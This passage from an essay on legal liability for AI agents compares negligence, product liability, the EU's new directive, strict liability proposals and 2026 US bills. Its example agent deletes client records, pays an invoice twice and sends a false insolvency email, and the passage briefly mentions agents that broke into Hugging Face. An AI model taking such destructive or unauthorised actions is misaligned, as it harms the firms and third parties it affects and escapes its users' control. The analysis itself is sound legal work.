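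On that reasoning, a wrong payment or deletion could easily count as a design defect. The insolvency email is a harder case, because the harm comes from its words. The partner could answer that its complaint is about the missing review step. Garcia framed her claim similarly.

Winning that argument would do little to help the partner, because American product liability covers only injury to people and damage to property other than the product itself. The partner's lost orders and the firm's second $40,000 fall into neither category. The client could recover if a court treats its records as property, which is also disputed in negligence.

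Ramakrishnan identifies other gaps in product liability, including for models that a company gives away or uses only internally. The agents that broke into Hugging Face mostly ran on an internal model, so Hugging Face could hardly have sued over a defective product.

### The European Union's directive

In the EU, Directive 2024/2853 settles the argument over whether software is a product. It counts software as a product, whether customers download it or use it over the internet, and treats an AI developer as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it commercially. The directive replaces a 1985 directive for products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. An agent first sold in March 2026 stays under the old rules unless a later update changes it substantially, in which case the date of the update determines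 which rules apply.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Among other things, courts must consider the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after it is sold. According to one of the directive's recitals, which guide interpretation but are not themselves rules, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop "unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Abungu makes much the same argument about developers who choose opaque designs.

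Claimants have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not carelessness. The directive makes the proof easier. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the developer refuses or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. Contract terms can't exclude or limit this liability, so the liability caps in a $200 subscription wouldn't apply.

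One defence also depends on foreseeability. A developer is not liable if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. In a 1997 case against the United Kingdom, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted similar wording in the old directive as referring to the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not the normal practice of the industry. The new directive also extends the relevant period for as long as the product stays within the manufacturer's control, so a developer that can still update its agent has to keep up with research after the sale.

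The defence may not help much with an agent's unplanned actions. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), an English case under the old directive, patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Doctors knew that some donated blood carried a virus, but for years no test could identify the infected bags. The High Court held that the defence is unavailable once people know of a risk, even if nobody can detect it in a particular item. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had taken a similar view in a 1995 case about an exploding mineral water bottle. An agent's developer is in much the same position, because it knows that some runs will lose a file but can't tell which.

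The directive's limits on who can sue, and for what, exclude most of the invoice example. Only individuals, not companies, can claim. They can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to property not used exclusively for work. They can also claim for destroyed or corrupted data, whether or not a file counts as property, but only if they don't use the data for work at all. A client could therefore claim the cost of restoring wedding photographs stored on the drive, but not business accounts. The directive doesn't cover pure economic loss, so it excludes both the duplicate payment and the partner's lost orders.

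Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. Germany's government approved its bill in December 2025. National laws should differ little, because the directive generally forbids stricter or looser rules. The main exception concerns the defence that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. Finland and Luxembourg excluded this defence under the 1985 directive, and the new directive lets states keep such exclusions. Other states may remove the defence for particular kinds of product if the public interest justifies it. A developer could therefore be liable for an undiscoverable defect in one member state but not in another.

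The European Commission also proposed a separate directive to help people prove that an AI company was at fault, but withdrew it in 2025. The directive could have covered some harm that falls outside product liability.

### Weil's case for strict liability

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Gabriel Weil would go further than product liability for the most advanced systems. He compares developing them to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. Someone injured by a neighbour's tiger doesn't have to prove that the neighbour was careless, and American courts apply the same rule to abnormally dangerous activities. Section 20 of the *Restatement (Third)* defines these as activities that are not in common use and that create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care.

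Weil is mainly concerned with the harm that remains after reasonable care, and with how not having to pay for it affects developers. Suppose the developer in the million-task example could spend $50,000 on research into a new safeguard that would halve the remaining $200,000 of losses. A court is unlikely to call a developer careless for leaving out a safeguard that nobody has invented. The table assumes that the developer bears the cost of the confirmation step and that every victim with a good claim sues.

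| What the developer does | Cost of precautions | Victims' losses | Developer's total cost under negligence | Developer's total cost under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $400,000 | $200,000 (the losses the step would have prevented) | $400,000 |
| Adds the confirmation step | $20,000 | $200,000 | $20,000 | $220,000 |
| Adds the step and does the research | $70,000 | $100,000 | $70,000 | $170,000 |

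A developer liable only for negligence saves money by stopping at the confirmation step and not researching other safeguards. Under strict liability, doing that research is its cheapest option and also minimizes the combined cost of precautions and losses. Strict liability therefore gives developers a reason to look for safeguards that courts would not know to ask about.

Some harm would be too large for any developer to pay for. Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* summarises Weil's proposal to require liability insurance that rises with a model's dangerous capabilities and to use punitive damages for uninsurable risks. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe and a one in ten chance of causing a much smaller accident of the same kind. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $1 billion. If courts would add $10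 billion in punitive damages for the smaller accident, the developer's expected punitive damages would also be $1 billion (0.1 × $10 billion).

Foreseeability would still matter, because Section 20 requires a foreseeable risk and even a strictly liable defendant pays only for the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous. The owner of a tiger is strictly liable if it bites a visitor, but not if the visitor trips over it while it is asleep. Weil therefore also wants courts to read foreseeability broadly. Otherwise a developer could admit that its activity was abnormally dangerous but avoid paying by arguing that this particular misbehaviour was not the danger anyone had in mind.

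In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil says that other scholars dispute only minor parts of his account of current law, but that his proposals are much more controversial. He renewed the argument with AI agents in mind in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (October 2026).

The comparison with tigers is strained for an office agent because thousands of firms may use one every day. Weil can reply that very few companies develop the underlying models, just as few people blast rock for the buildings that everyone uses. The requirement of physical harm is harder to overcome. Courts also resist strict liability where care would have prevented the harm. In *Indiana Harbor Belt v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner refused to hold the shipper strictly liable because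 the leak seemed to result from somebody's carelessness, which negligence law could deal with. A developer would argue that negligence law can also deal with any deletion that a backup would have made harmless.

### Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence

Ramakrishnan thinks negligence suits general-purpose models better, partly because it applies to any careless conduct, whether or not the company has sold a product. He also argues that it takes better account of benefits to people other than the developer. Suppose a free model brings the public $10 million of benefits, earns its developer $500,000 and causes $1 million of harm despite all reasonable care. Under strict liability, the developer would lose $500,000 by releasing the model, so it wouldn't, and the public would be $9 million worse off. Under negligence, a jury can count all the benefits when it decides whether the release was reasonable.

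This argument is strong for free research tools but much weaker for the invoice agent, whose benefits go mainly to paying customers. In the million-task example, each task saves a customer a dollar and the remaining losses average 20 cents a task, so the developer could add 20 cents to the price and still find buyers. Strict liability would then spread the cost over everyone who uses the agent, instead of leaving it with five strangers who got nothing from the agent.

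The same reply applies to some broader worries about innovation. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) warned that two bills, one of them on product liability, would set back American AI and the economy. If an agent's revenue can't cover the cost of its accidents even at a higher price, the agent may be doing more harm than good. But a small company may not survive long enough to adjust its prices, because a $40,000 claim could arrive before it has earned anything. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Liability Report* (2025) considers a compromise that gives developers some immunity if they adopt safeguards.

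Negligence can also give a developer a stronger incentive than strict liability does when a catastrophe would bankrupt it. In Ramakrishnan's example from earlier, a $200 million safety programme lowers the chance of a $200 billion catastrophe from 0.5% to 0.1%. If the developer has only $45 billion to lose, the programme reduces its expected payments under strict liability from $225 million to $45 million, which saves $180 million, less than the programme costs. Under negligence, a developer that adopts the programme owes nothing, so it saves the whole $225 million. This advantage exists only within a narrow range of assets, since a developer with $30 billion would skip the programme under either rule, and one with $60 billion would adopt it under both.

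Ramakrishnan would change negligence law by letting juries infer carelessness from some malfunctions. He would also widen the duty of care to cover financial and emotional harm when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. That could help the partner, because falsely announcing that a company is insolvent resembles a wrong that people commit. Deleting a folder to free space and paying a bill twice look more like clumsy mistakes, so the wider duty may not cover them.

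For commercial agents, Weil has the stronger argument about who should bear the remaining harm. Ramakrishnan's wider duty addresses the law's failure to cover most financial loss, which strict liability alone would not fix.

### Users' control and insurance

A developer can object that it doesn't control how customers use its agent. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's media and technology regulator, explains that model developers are usually best placed to shape an agent's basic behaviour but know little about how customers will use it. Businesses further down the chain know how it will be used but have less chance to change its behaviour. The paper warns that strict liability might lead to "unscoped liability and moral hazards". A firm that expects the developer to pay for every accident may take less care, for example by giving the agent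 access to its whole shared drive.

Courts could limit this by dividing the loss according to fault, as they do in negligence. A model product liability bill from the campaign group Future of Life Institute (2026) takes a different approach. The developer of an advanced AI model would remain its manufacturer unless someone else "substantially and unforeseeably" altered it, and contracts shifting the developer's liability to other businesses would be void. The bill is meant to stop developers avoiding responsibility, but it still relies on foreseeability to decide when a customer's changes relieve them of it.

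Its companion bill would impose strict liability only for catastrophic harm. The Future of Life Institute argues that victims can't prove negligence when a few companies hold the evidence about design, training and safety. The client in the invoice example has the same problem, though the amounts involved are far from catastrophic.

Insurance is the weakest point in the case for strict liability, because many customers' agents run on the same model. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance of a $40,000 loss in a year. If the losses are independent, an insurer expects about ten claims, or $400,000, and will rarely see more than 20. If one flaw causes all the losses, the expected cost is still $400,000, but the insurer faces a 1% chance of paying $40 million at once. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording they can use to exclude generative AI claims from general liability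 policies.

Lawmakers faced a similar problem with nuclear power. Since 1957, American law has required nuclear operators to carry private insurance and has limited their liability. Operators now also have to contribute to a common fund after a large accident. Another option is to tax risky development directly. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, Weil objects that regulators can't easily see how much a particular decision by an AI company adds to the overall risk, but can more often trace harm to a particular system after it happens.

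### Which harms each rule covers

| Rule | Second $40,000 payment | Deleted client records | False insolvency email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | Rarely, because the loss is financial | If the records count as property | Rarely, because the loss is financial |
| Negligence with Ramakrishnan's wider duty | Probably not | Perhaps | Quite possibly |
| American product liability | No | If the agent is a product and the records count as property | No |
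| EU directive | No | Only a person's private data | No |
| Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities | No | Very unlikely | No |

The firm may still have a contract claim for the payment, and the partner may have a defamation claim. In most rows of the table, the claim fails because of the kind of loss, not because the loss was unforeseeable. Abolishing the foreseeability tests alone would therefore do little for people harmed through email and payments.

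### Official reviews and bills in Congress

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement of July 2026 describes English law without changing it, so victims still cannot recover damages in negligence for harm that no reasonable developer could have foreseen. Britain's product liability statute, the Consumer Protection Act 1987, covers goods and electricity. Software supplied over the internet probably falls outside it, and so does damage to business property. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, is reviewing the Act, partly because of AI.

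Most of the Singapore working group thought that contract and negligence could handle many cases, perhaps with some adaptation. But IMDA's paper leaves open who should bear the loss when everybody had put the relevant safeguards in place and the agent still did something unexpected. It suggests looking at how transparent each party was, who benefits from the agent and whether it was reasonable to rely on it, but makes no specific recommendations.

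The Trump administration has said that it prefers lawsuits to new rules. Stanciuc reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". This overstates how well current law protects victims, because developers would use the law's existing limits in their defence.

At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, the law professor Paul Ohm praised the common law's flexibility but urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that most Republicans on the subcommittee were more concerned about falling behind China. The subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, disagreed and called agents "a product" whose makers should pay if they design it recklessly.

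Hawley sponsored two of the main bills. The AI LEAD Act, which he and the Democrat Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would create a federal product liability claim for AI. Bexis (2025) lists four routes to liability: negligent design, negligent failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and strict liability for an unreasonably dangerous defect. The bill has no separate claim for manufacturing defects. Claimants would still have to show proximate cause, according to PolicyRisk, though a court could infer a defect from some incidents. The bill's definition of harm includes financial and reputational injury, so it could cover losses like those from the duplicate payment and the insolvency email, which ordinary product liability doesn't cover. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* text also includes a title on unconscionable limits on liability, which could threaten the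 developers' caps.

Hawley's AI Agent Accountability Act, which he announced with the Democrat Chris Murphy on 1 October 2026, is about hacking. According to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a developer would face civil and criminal liability if it failed to take reasonable steps to prevent hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of it. This would extend a statute that has required intention to cover constructive knowledge. The Act would probably not cover any of the harms in the invoice example, because the firm gave the agent its access.

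Other proposals keep a negligence standard. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, a draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026 combines a duty to prevent foreseeable harm with negligence, strict liability and warranty claims. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. Depending on its wording, that draft might displace California's ban on the autonomy defence. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would support standards for recording what a user has authorised an agent to do. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive booking than expected. Even a good record of that request would not show what the user meant by "good".

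| Proposal | Does the developer's care or foresight matter? |
|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Yes for negligent design and warnings, less for strict liability |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Yes, through reasonable safeguards and what the developer should have known |
| Blackburn's draft | Yes for the general duty, less for strict liability |
| CLAIM Act | No, at least as to reasonable care |

The CLAIM Act (Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct) departs furthest from current law. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it as a discussion draft on 7 October 2026. It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. That would remove the main obstacle for the five people left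 with $40,000 losses, as long as the final text covers losses like theirs. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will have to start again.
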